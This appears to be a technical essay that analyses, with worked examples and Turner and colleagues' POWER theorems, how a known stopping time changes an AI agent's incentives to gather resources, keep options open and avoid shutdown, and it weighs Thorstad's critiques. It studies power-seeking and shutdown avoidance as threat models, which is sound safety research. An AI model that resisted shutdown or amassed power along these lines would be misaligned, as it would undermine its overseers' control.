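# How a known deadline changes an AI agent's incentives to seek power and keep options open

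## Setting up the problem of an agent with a known stopping time

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a series of actions to pursue a goal. Many agents stop acting when they reach a limit set by a developer, such as a number of steps, a budget of tool calls or a closing date. An agent that knows in advance when it will stop has a *known stop*. The number of steps it has left is its *remaining horizon*, written h.

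A known stopping time affects an old worry in AI safety, that highly capable agents will seek power. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell all expected this, because money, influence and continued operation help with nearly any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the hypothesis into theorems. But the benefits of power come later, and an agent close to its stopping time has little time left to use them. In simple models, we can calculate whether gaining power still benefits such an agent, and whether it does better to wait or to hurry.

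### A vending agent with h days left

Researchers already test agents of this kind. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine, where they have to balance stock, place orders, set prices and pay daily fees. Epoch AI describes a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which runs for one simulated year and scores a model only on its final money balance.

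A much smaller version is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a vending agent has h days left and one machine, at a site with room for only two. Each morning it picks one of three actions. It can work, which earns 1 that day. It can gather resources by spending the day installing a second machine, which earns nothing that day but raises its earnings to 2 on every later day that it works. Or it can wait, which earns nothing but lets it learn something useful, such as the next day's weather.

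In planning theory, such a problem is a Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines one by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving to each next state, and the reward for taking a given action in a given state. In the example, the state is the number of machines and the reward is the day's takings. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, and an optimal policy maximizes that value.

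When the number of steps is fixed, backward induction finds the optimal policy. The method starts at the stop, where nothing remains to earn, and works towards the present. Chen and colleagues number the steps forwards; counting the steps left instead, the rule is

V(s, 0) = 0

V(s, h) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, h − 1) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state with h steps left is the highest available total of the current reward and the expected value of the next state with h − 1 steps left.

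For the vending agent, two machines with h days left are worth 2h. With one machine and one day left, working earns 1 and installing earns nothing. With two days left, working both days earns 2, and so does installing today and selling from two machines tomorrow. The table continues these calculations but omits the option to wait. Each entry assumes the agent chooses optimally from the next day on.

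| Days left (h) | Work today | Install today | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Work |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Install |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Install |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | Install |

The second machine is a small example of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that some means, such as resources or survival, are useful for most final goals. An owner who wants profit, one who wants to sell as many drinks as possible and one who wants to pay off a debt would all find a second machine useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates two claims that people often confuse, that power would be useful to have and that it is rational to pursue. The second doesn't follow from the first, because pursuing power can get in the way of the agent's goal. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible gains nothing by hoarding resources on the way, since that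 would delay the delivery. Likewise, owning a second machine helps in every row of the table, even with one day left, when it would double the takings, but installing one pays only when at least three days remain.

Gallow also disputes the scope of the claim, finding that agents with randomly drawn desires are biased towards choices that leave more choices open later, but not towards acquiring resources as such. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it, roughly, as the best reward an agent could obtain from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

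*Option value* is what an agent gains from being able to choose later, with more information, instead of committing now. Suppose the agent must fill its machine for tomorrow with either cold drinks or hot soup, and hot and cold weather are equally likely. In hot weather the drinks earn 4 and the soup nothing, and in cold weather the reverse is true. If the agent orders today, it can expect to earn 2. If it waits for the forecast before ordering, it earns 4, so the option value is 2.

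Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the general formula from a tract of land that its owner can preserve or irreversibly develop in either of two periods:

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

B₀ and B₁ are the later benefits of preserving and of developing, and E is the average over what the owner does not yet know. The result is never negative, because choosing after the news arrives does at least as well on average as choosing before it. Fisher shows that the option to postpone building a factory, which economists had analysed separately, has a value of the same form. The OECD calls the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment quasi-option value.

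Fisher points out that waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and can still act on it. A known stopping time can prevent the agent from acting on what it learns. If the vending agent's last day comes before the forecast, the option value of waiting is zero, however informative the forecast would have been. The formula also leaves out what the agent loses by waiting, here a day's sales, so the analyst has to subtract that separately.

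### Fixed stops, random stops and discounting

Writers use the word "horizon" in at least three ways. It can mean a fixed stopping time, where rewards up to that time count in full and later rewards count for nothing. It can mean a constant chance of stopping, where the agent continues after each step with probability γ, however long it has already run. Writers also use it in connection with discounting, where a reward t steps away has weight γ^t because the agent or its designer prefers early rewards to late ones. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give inflation and interest as reasons for this preference.

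A constant survival chance γ and a discount factor γ lead to the same choices. Suppose an agent would receive rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on if it ran for ever. It collects r₀ for certain. It collects r₁ only if it survives once, which has probability γ, and r₂ only if it survives twice, which has probability γ². Its expected total is therefore

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

This is exactly the discounted sum that an immortal agent with discount factor γ would maximise. Dewanto and Gallagher state the identity formally and give someone shutting down a robot as one example of such a random stop. If every reward is 1, the sum is the expected number of steps, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent with a 0.9 chance of surviving each step therefore lasts ten steps on average, and one with a 0.99 chance lasts a hundred. Chen and colleagues call this number the effective horizon of a discounted problem,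 because it sets the time scale over which future rewards still matter.

An agent that discounts geometrically and has survived to step 500 gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γ^t, just as it did on its first step. Measured from the start, these weights are all smaller by a factor of γ^500, but multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) observe in *Time Consistent Discounting*. The best action therefore depends on the agent's state and not on how long it has been running.

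Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) checked this in simulation in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. Their agent could take a reward of 4 at any step, or pass it up for six steps and collect 1,000. At discount factors of 0.4 and below, it took the small reward throughout a run of 200 steps, and at 0.6 and above it always waited for the large one. At 0.5 it did not consistently choose either, which they attributed to errors in the planning algorithm. They detected no change of plan in any run.

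Suppose the vending agent has a 2/3 chance of continuing after each day, so it can expect to run for three days in all. Working every day is worth 3 and installing first is worth 4, just as with a fixed stop three days away. Now suppose the second machine breaks down permanently on the third day, while the agent is still running. Under the random stop, the agent can again expect three days, so it should install a replacement, as it should after every later breakdown, whereas under the fixed stop it is on its last day and should work. An analyst who models a fixed stop as a random one with the same average length can therefore predict the agent's first choice correctly but be wrong about what it should do on the last day.

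The identity holds only if the survival chance is constant and known. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) gives the general version, in which the weight on step n is the probability that the run lasts at least n steps, for any random length. A fixed stop is the special case in which that probability is 1 up to the stop and 0 beyond it. The weights also change if the survival chance is constant but the agent does not know it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) models the agent's uncertainty about a constant stopping rate with a gamma distribution and derives a survival probability of 1/(1 + t/β)^α. The implied stopping rate is α/(β + t), which falls as t grows. Each step survived is evidence that stops are rare, so the agent gives relatively more weight to distant rewards as time passes, whereas an agent with a fixed stop has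 fewer steps left to consider.

The chance of stopping must also not depend on what the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a single γ may misrepresent cases where stopping depends on states or actions, such as when the agent can influence its own shutdown.

An agent can have both a fixed stopping time and a discount factor, and whichever gives the shorter horizon mostly determines how far ahead the agent plans. With γ = 0.99 and no stop, a steady reward of 1 per step has a total discounted value of 100. With a stop ten steps away, the total is about 9.6, close to the undiscounted 10. With a stop a thousand steps away, it is within 0.01 of 100, and the agent can plan almost as if the stop did not exist.

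### Why the agent needs a clock

An example in Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's *Reinforcement Learning* shows that the best choice can depend heavily on h. An agent chooses once among three branches and then stays on the one it chose. The first gives a reward of 2 per step from the third step on, the second gives 10 per step from the sixth, and the third gives 11 per step from the seventh. With five steps in all, the first branch yields a total of 6 and the others yield nothing. With discounting at γ = 0.9 and no stopping time, the three are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly the best choice, however long the agent has already been running.

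With a fixed stopping time h, the totals are 2(h − 2), 10(h − 5) and 11(h − 6) once each branch has begun to pay. The branch that pays 2 is best for h from 3 to 5, the branch that pays 10 is best from 6 to 15, and the branch that pays 11 is best from 17 on, with the last two tied at 16. (Kaelbling and colleagues say the branch that pays 10 is best at h = 1,000, but under their payoffs it totals 9,950, while the branch that pays 11 totals 10,934.) No single discount factor reproduces this pattern, because the best branch under a given discount factor does not change with h.

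A policy for a fixed stopping time must therefore give an action for each combination of state and steps left. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent that takes the best action for h remaining steps, then the best for h − 1, and so on down to 1. The rule for choosing an action in each state need not change at every step. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to a problem in physics, divides the optimal policy into a phase in which the rule stays constant and a phase near the end in which it varies. The vending agent's policy has this form, since it installs whenever three or more days remain and reconsiders only in the last two. How early the varying phase begins depends on how long the slowest worthwhile investment takes to produce a net gain.

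An agent can follow such a policy only if it can tell how much time is left. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* with a two-state game that lasts T steps. The agent starts in a safe state, where staying gives no reward. It can jump to the other state for a reward of 1, but it can never return, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to stay for T − 1 steps and jump on the last. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't carry out this plan, because the safe state looks the same on every step. The best it can do is never jump. Pardo and colleagues conclude that the state description should include the remaining time.

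Leaving the remaining time out of an agent's observations can also make it learn a worse policy. In another of their tests, an agent had three steps to reach one of two goals on a grid, and each move carried a penalty of 1. When both goals were out of reach, the agent that could see the remaining time stayed put, while the agent that could not see it headed for the nearest goal even then. An agent does not need to see the remaining time to act optimally on this grid, but the second agent learned the wrong behavior because, during training, the same position sometimes led to a goal and sometimes to a sudden end of the episode.

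A language model that is told about a deadline may not act on it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a standard agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost the same number of searches with a budget of 30 as with a budget of 100 (13.77 and 14.24 on average). In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues asked five frontier agents to estimate at each step how much of their budget the rest of the task would need. Strong agents were not reliably good at this (the correlation was about 0.35), though training improved the skill. Anyone predicting a model's behaviour near a stop should check that it keeps track of the time before assuming that it has any of the incentives below.

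An agent can act differently as its stopping time approaches without having changed its mind. Lattimore and Hutter call an agent time-consistent if it later does what it earlier planned to do, and they prove that an agent with a fixed lifetime is time-consistent. The vending agent that stops installing machines two days before the end planned to do so from the beginning, so an observer would be wrong to interpret the switch as a change of goals.

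The proof does not cover an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Lattimore and Hutter offer such an agent, which looks two steps ahead, a prize that grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 and so on. At each step the agent prefers the larger prize one step later, so it never collects and earns nothing. An agent with a fixed stopping time and no discounting would take the prize at its last opportunity, so a planner that always looks ten steps ahead does not model an agent that will stop after ten steps.

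### What the analyst must settle before calculating

Before calculating anything, the analyst has to specify how the agent is rewarded. Reward may arrive at each step, as in the table above, or as a single score at the end, as in Vending-Bench 2, or it may depend only on whether the agent meets a target. Backward induction handles all three with small changes. For a score at the end, the analyst sets the reward at every step to zero and replaces V(s, 0) = 0 with the score of the final state. For a target, V(s, 0) is 1 if the agent has met it and 0 if not. In both cases the state has to include whatever counts towards the result, such as the money earned so far.

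To predict how an agent scored at the end will behave, we need to know what the score counts. If it counts only cash in hand, the vending agent behaves as in the table, because its final cash is the sum of its daily takings. If it also counts each machine at a resale value of more than 1, installing a machine on the last day adds more to the score than working, so the incentive to gather resources lasts until the stop.

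When the agent's goal is to reach a target, the value of a resource depends on whether it changes the chance of success. With three days left and a target of 4, the agent must install the extra machine at once, because no other plan reaches the target. With a target of 3, it can succeed by installing the machine or by just working, so the machine has no value to it. With a target of 5, it fails whatever it does, so no action is better than another in the model. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) studies a similar objective, in which the agent tries to reach a set of target states before it falls into a state that ends the process. Adding a discount factor to that objective acts as a random deadline, so the agent maximises the chance of reaching the target before both extinction and the deadline.

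The calculations that follow also assume that the agent does not care about what happens after its last action, so V(s, 0) is zero. If it does care, V(s, 0) is no longer zero, and resources it leaves behind can still serve its goal. We then can't conclude that power loses its use as the stop approaches.

A time limit during training does not determine which case applies. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible before a time limit, and it learned to throw itself forward and fall at the end. They trained another version in episodes of only 200 steps but set the learning algorithm to count the value of continuing past the limit. That version learned to hop for at least a million steps.

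The last question is whether the agent can delay the stop, bring it forward or prevent it. Until a later section takes up that question, we assume it can't.

Once these choices are made, the analyst starts with a measure of power and its built-in discount factor, then recomputes the measure for h remaining steps. The analyst can then find the break-even horizon, below which the agent gives up more reward to gain power than the power returns, and calculate the value of the option to wait. The next step is to check whether the deadline makes risky or hurried action optimal. The last two steps, which make sense only after the others, are to let the agent change its stopping time and then to compare the predictions with how language models behave in experiments.

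## Choosing a measure of power and checking its discount factor

To work out whether an agent near its stop still gains from power, we need to measure how much power it has in each state. One candidate is *empowerment*, a measure from information theory. In a world without chance events, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. For an agent with a known stop, we could set n to the number of steps left. However, Turner and colleagues show that empowerment can mislead. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, however large n is. In another, two states have the same empowerment for every n, although only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate reward and a later one independently.

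Their own measure, POWER, takes account of reward along the whole path:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

To calculate it, we draw a random reward function R that gives every state a reward between 0 and 1. We find V*(s, γ), the largest discounted total reward an agent could collect under R, starting from state s. We subtract R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent receives it whatever it does next. E is the average over all the reward functions we might have drawn.

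The factor in front normalises the total. After the subtraction, the first reward that counts is one step away, so the discount weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), one less than the effective horizon. Dividing by their sum gives a weighted average reward per step, so POWER stays between 0 and 1 and has a finite limit as γ approaches 1. But an agent with a POWER of 2/3 could have an effective horizon of three steps or three thousand, so we can't tell from POWER alone whether it has time to recover the reward it gives up by investing.

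### Three states worked by hand

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with an environment of eight states. The agent starts at a junction, where it can enter the left room, enter the right room, or shut down permanently. Each room has an entrance, where the agent can't stay, plus an upper and a lower state. In the right room, the agent can stay in the upper or lower state or switch between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state, but from the upper state it must go straight back to the lower one. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

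An agent in the shutdown state can only stay there, so it receives the same reward at every step. The average of that reward is 1/2, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2 at every γ. With independent rewards of this kind, no state can have lower POWER.

From the lower state of the right room, the agent picks the better of two states and stays there. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the POWER is 2/3, again at every γ. An agent that had to commit to one of the two states before learning its reward function would expect only 1/2. The difference of 1/6 is an option value in Fisher's sense, where what the agent learns is its own reward function.

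The lower state of the left room is the interesting one. Call its reward a and the upper state's reward b. If a is larger, the agent stays and earns a at every step. If b is larger, it alternates, earning b, a, b, a and so on, which has a weighted average of (b + γa)/(1 + γ). A single formula, (max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ), covers both cases. Averaging over the draws gives

POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

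This is 2/3 at γ = 0, about 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and 7/12 (about 0.58) at γ = 1. An agent that counts only the next step has the same two choices here as in the right room, but a more patient agent also counts the forced return.

A change in γ can reverse the ranking of two states. In an early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues compare a state that offers an immediate choice between two permanent endpoints with a state where the agent must wait one step before choosing among three. The first has a POWER of 2/3. The second has a POWER of (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, because the agent has no control over the next step and then takes the best of three draws. The second state has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3, an effective horizon of more than three steps.

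If a corridor of ℓ forced steps leads to a state with POWER P, the POWER at the start of the corridor is (1 − γ^ℓ) times the average reward plus γ^ℓ times P. For a ten-step corridor leading to the free choice in the right room, this is 0.65 at γ = 0.99, 0.56 at γ = 0.9 and almost exactly 1/2 at γ = 0.5.

A *power-seeking action* is one that leads to states with more POWER than an alternative action does. As these examples show, whether an action meets this definition can depend on the discount factor γ, so a claim that an agent seeks power is incomplete until we specify γ.

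### What "most reward functions" means

The paper's best-known conclusion is that power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here refers to the different ways of reassigning a reward function's rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues call the set of all these reassignments the reward function's orbit. One action tends to be optimal over another if, in every orbit, at least as many reassignments favour the first as favour the second.

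The proofs rest on symmetry. Suppose both further states of the left room have reward 1 and all other states have reward 0, so that going left is optimal. If we swap the reward of each state in the left room with that of its counterpart in the right room, going right becomes optimal. The same swap turns every reassignment of rewards that favours left into one that favours right. The reverse isn't always true, because the agent can stay in the upper state of the right room but not of the left. At least as many reassignments therefore favour going right as going left.

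But the vote can tie, because "most" guarantees only that the favored action is at least as good as the other under at least half of the reassignments in each orbit. The vote also counts every reassignment equally, however unlikely a developer is to choose it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### Which results need which discount factor

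The theorems that hold for every discount factor γ require an exact match between two sets of options. The rest allow a looser match but apply only when γ = 1.

In the first group, an option is a full record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. In the second group, an option is only the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, which excludes states it only passes through on the way.

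| Result | γ | Main condition | Conclusion for most reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | Any | One state's options contain a copy of another's | The first state has at least as much POWER |
| Proposition 6.9 | Any | One action's options contain a copy of another's, and the agent has no other route to the states involved | The first action leads to at least as much POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal |
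| Proposition 6.12 | 1 | One state's long-run options contain a copy of another's | The first state has at least as much POWER |
| Theorem 6.13 | 1 | One set of long-run options contains a copy of another, and neither shares states with the remaining options | The agent is at least as likely to end up in the first set |
| Corollary 6.14 | 1 | The agent can settle permanently in at least two different states | The agent tends not to end up in any particular one of them |

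The claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown comes from Corollary 6.14. Shutdown is usually one of several states in which an agent can settle, and because the agent can't leave it, it can settle in another only if it never enters shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of long-run options open. They conclude that most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's usual score.

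At γ = 1 the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run, so a finite delay or loss of reward makes no difference. In the early version, Turner and colleagues use a textbook gridworld with eleven states in which the agent can settle, one of which represents shutdown. If rewards are identically distributed across states, they find that 10/11 of reward functions favour avoiding shutdown in the limit as γ approaches 1. They add that this holds however complex the action needed to prevent shutdown is. An agent with a known deadline can't ignore the reward it loses by preventing shutdown, because it has only a limited number of steps in which to recover it.

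In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) takes the results for every γ to cover shutdown in the eight-state environment too, while acknowledging in a footnote that Turner and colleagues rely on Corollary 6.14. The results for every γ do not cover shutdown there, because an agent that shuts down is in its permanent state from the first step, while an agent that goes right spends its first step in the entrance to a room. Swapping the names of states therefore cannot turn the shutdown path into the path to the right.

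The problem affects the conclusion as well as the proof. Suppose two of the eight states have reward 0 and the other six have reward 1. There are 28 ways to place the two zeros. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, seven of these placements make shutting down optimal and going right suboptimal. In six of the seven, one zero falls on the right room's entrance and the other falls anywhere except the shutdown state. In the seventh, the zeros fall on the right room's upper and lower states. Only six placements make going right optimal and shutting down suboptimal. In these, one zero falls on the shutdown state and the other falls anywhere except the right room's entrance. More placements therefore favor shutting down, by seven to six. At γ = 1, the single step in the entrance no longer matters, and more placements favor going right, by seven to one.

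Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with the discount factor γ. A state with strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 therefore also has more for agents that are patient enough, even if not infinitely patient. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment.

Continuity of POWER doesn't determine which actions are optimal, and Turner and colleagues leave that connection to future work. In the example with two zeros, the vote changes as soon as γ drops below 1, because going right and shutting down often tie on long-run average reward and the reward in the entrance then determines which is better. If rewards are independent draws from a continuous range, ties almost never happen and the figure of 10/11 is a genuine limit, but that limit doesn't provide a value of γ at which the tendency becomes strong.

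At the other extreme, an agent with γ = 0 is greedy and considers only the next reward. If rewards are identically distributed and each action leads with certainty to a different state, every action has the same chance of leading to the highest reward. From the junction, going left, going right and shutting down are each best a third of the time, because the choice inside each room affects only later rewards.

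POWER still differs between states at γ = 0. The right room's entrance has a POWER of 2/3 because two states lie one step beyond it, while shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. Going right is therefore a power-seeking action at γ = 0, but a greedy agent is no more likely to take it.

### Short-term and long-term POWER

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), distinguishes short-term POWER, measured at γ near 0, from long-term POWER, measured at γ near 1. In its example, an agent can move up, move down or stay where it is. Moving down leads to the state with more immediate successors, so it counts as seeking short-term POWER compared with moving up. Moving up preserves more long-run options, so it counts as seeking long-term POWER compared with moving down. Turner suggests that greedier agents might tend to accumulate short-term POWER, and very patient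 agents long-term POWER.

Two of his results limit what we can learn from γ = 1. If every state can reach every other, all states have the same POWER at γ = 1, because the agent can always get to the state it prefers and the time this takes doesn't matter. And if the agent can stay where it is, no other action leads to more expected POWER. At γ = 1, POWER can therefore fall when the agent permanently loses options, but it doesn't rise when the agent gathers resources. For example, a vending agent that owns one machine and can always install a second has at least as much POWER as an agent that already owns two. This makes γ = 1 a poor choice for studying whether gathering resources benefits the agent, since the whole advantage of owning a resource early is the time it saves.

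Edouard Harris and Simon Suo, working at the company Gladstone AI, calculated POWER in a series of gridworlds. They sampled reward functions by drawing each cell's reward independently from a uniform distribution, computed the optimal policy for each function, and averaged the results. On a three-by-three grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner. The agent can reach any cell within two steps from the centre but may need four from a corner.

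In a larger maze, Harris and Suo compared two junctions that offer the same number of immediate moves. The agent can reach any cell within seven steps from the more central junction, but needs at least ten to reach the far corner from the other. For a short-sighted agent, all junctions have about the same POWER and dead ends have the least. For a far-sighted agent, POWER is highest in a few cells near the centre. As they raised γ from 0.01 to 0.99, the highest POWER shifted from many local junctions to these few central cells. They found the same contrast between low and high γ on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

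Their animation of the sweep scales the colours in each frame to the highest and lowest POWER in that frame, so the colours show which cells rank highest at a given γ but not how large the differences in POWER are. If one cell is ten steps from another, their POWER can differ by at most 1 − γ^10, since the agent could walk from one to the other. At γ = 0.99 that limit is less than 0.1, and it approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. The central cells stand out most clearly in the animation at discount factors where the agent loses little reward per step by being elsewhere.

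Harris and Suo also state that POWER always increases with γ. This is true in their mazes, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not in general. For example, the POWER of the lower state of the left room falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises. Harris and Suo reason correctly that the agent's total value rises with γ, but POWER divides that total by a sum of weights that also rises.

In reply to a reader's question, Harris describes how to test a known stopping time in the same framework by sending the agent to an inescapable "death" state after N turns. The discount factor in their published sweep doesn't model a known stopping time, because it stays the same throughout the agent's life. It also doesn't limit how far ahead the agent can plan. An agent with γ = 0.01 can foresee the distant future but gives it almost no weight.

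### When more POWER is a detour

Even with the right γ, the action that leads to more POWER is not always the best one. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner imagines a student who can go to college and then choose one of two careers, or go to trade school and then choose either a third career or college. Suppose only the careers give reward, each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. College then has a POWER of about 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws, and trade school has about 3/4, the average of the highest of three. But in two cases out of three the best career requires college, so the student should go straight to college.

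Gallow's distinction between what is useful and what is rational to pursue therefore also applies to POWER. POWER averages how well the agent could do across possible goals, while the best action depends on the goal it actually has. With a deadline, the agent loses more by taking a detour to gain power.

Agents also gain and spend POWER as they pursue a goal. Turner compares this to a consumer who earns money to spend it. A drop in POWER late in a run is therefore weak evidence that the agent is responding to its deadline, since an agent with no deadline would also give up options as it neared its goal.

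POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally, which can give odd results. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues propose a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Their example has five possible endpoints, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among 10^(10^10). With uniform rewards and γ = 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once the agent learns the routes to the three easy endpoints, and would rise to 5/6 if it could find all five. Learning can therefore increase a real agent's power, but it also takes time.

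*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking so far: optimal policies under symmetric distributions of reward, learned goals under certain assumptions about training, and reinforcement learning in small gridworlds. The paper also cites Turner's own warning that trained policies do not, in general, optimise reward, so a result about optimal policies may not describe a trained system.

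### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the wider case for AI catastrophe. His first objection, which he calls *premise shifting*, is that the case needs many intelligent agents to pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, but Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They then conjecture, by extrapolation, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. POWER is also only the ability to achieve one's own goals, which Thorstad notes could include benefiting humanity, drinking green tea or saving the whales.

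Thorstad is right about the gap, and Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. But a smaller claim can still matter. Thorstad grants that their argument would succeed if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent their own shutdown. Asking whether an agent has a reason to resist being stopped, or to collect resources beforehand, doesn't require a premise about all of humanity. For that question, the limits on the discount factor γ are a more serious problem than the missing step to catastrophe.

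The second objection, *threat durability*, is that the danger might be easy to remove. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of those in either room, and by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions favour entering it at least as much as going left or right. If we accept this result, we could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. We might reject it because all the sheep-counting states are really alike, but then we give up the state counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

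A defender can answer the first half by pointing out that the argument counts reward functions across a whole orbit, while a real agent has only one. If that agent wants something outside Dreamland, learning that Dreamland exists gives it no reason to go there. The second half is harder to answer. We can say that states should count separately only when the agent might value them differently, which would merge the sheep-counting states into one. But then the result depends on how we divide the world into states, which we have to defend with evidence about what the agent could come to value. The division can also hide differences. If each state included a complete log of past actions, and the agent always had the same number of actions, every state would lead to the same branching tree of futures. With identically distributed rewards, all states would then have equal POWER.

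The third objection, *motivational inertness*, concerns the meaning of "most". Thorstad describes an agent that values the shutdown state at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it prefers to shut down. Many reassignments of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The existence of many such reassignments also doesn't show that the agent was lucky to get its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes would not make it more likely.

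The strongest reply comes from later work in Turner's thesis, which replaces reassignments of reward with the settings of a decision-making or training procedure. If a developer can direct the procedure towards many different outcomes by changing its settings, most settings produce power-seeking under conditions Turner specifies, and the proportion grows with the amount of power at stake. This brings the argument closer to how developers make real systems. But Turner still counts settings without estimating how likely developers are to choose each one, so his result doesn't provide the probability that Thorstad asks for. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction.

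The objection is weaker when we know the agent's goal. If the vending agent's reward is its daily takings, we don't need to count the other reward functions it might have had, because backward induction gives its best action directly. We need POWER when the goal is unknown, and then the discount factor has to represent the future the agent actually has.

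## Recalculating power when a fixed number of steps remains

We can model a known stop exactly by making the state a pair (s, h), where s is the agent's situation and h is the number of steps left. Each action changes the situation as before and lowers h by 1. When h reaches 0, the agent enters a stopped state and never leaves it.

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) uses the standard definition of a policy in a finite-horizon problem, which is a list of decision rules, one for each time step. Turner and colleagues consider only policies that apply the same rule at every step. A single rule that takes the clock as an input can do anything a list of rules can, so we can apply Turner and colleagues' definitions to problems with a known deadline. The results below follow from those definitions, but they are not published theorems.

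### The γ = 1 results no longer rank anything

The γ = 1 theorems compare the shares of time an agent spends in different states over the long run. If the agent is certain to stop after h steps, every policy spends the rest of an endless run in the stopped state. Every policy therefore has the same long-run average reward, every state has the same POWER, and every action counts as optimal. The corollary behind the claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown doesn't apply here, because it requires at least two states in which the agent can settle and there is only one.

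This depends on how we model the stop. Thorstad used his Dreamland example to show that what the theorems imply about shutdown changes if we model it as many states instead of one, and the same is true here. Suppose the agent stays for ever in the situation it has reached when time runs out, so that each final situation is a separate permanent state. The γ = 1 results then depend on how many final situations the agent can still reach. Shutting down early leaves only one, so the results again count against it. This version suits an agent whose score depends only on the final situation, such as how much money it has at the end. Unless stated otherwise, we assume from here on that the agent earns reward as it goes, so we use a single stopped state.

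### Copies of options still count

The results that hold for every γ still hold in a modified form. For each action, we list how often the agent could visit each situation in the h steps left, then look for copies by swapping names as before.

Suppose action A's list contains a copy of action B's, and some reward function makes B strictly better than A. Total reward is the number of visits to each situation multiplied by its reward, summed over all situations. If we swap the rewards of the same pairs of situations that were swapped to make the copy, A becomes worth at least as much as B was, and B becomes worth no more than A was, so A is now strictly better. Every reward function that favours B therefore has a partner in the same orbit that favours A, so B can't be favoured by more of the orbit's reward functions than A is. This doesn't depend on the run being endless, so it holds for any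 h and needs no discounting.

In Turner and colleagues' two-room environment, for example, going right still does at least as well as going left in the vote, whatever h is. With one or two steps left, the rooms are copies of each other and the vote is tied. With three or more, going right gives the agent strictly more options, because it can spend two consecutive steps in the upper state of the right room but not in the upper state of the left room.

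The argument doesn't apply to early shutdown in that environment, again because of the step in the room's entrance. In the earlier example with two zero rewards, shutting down beats going right by seven votes to six whenever h is at least 2.

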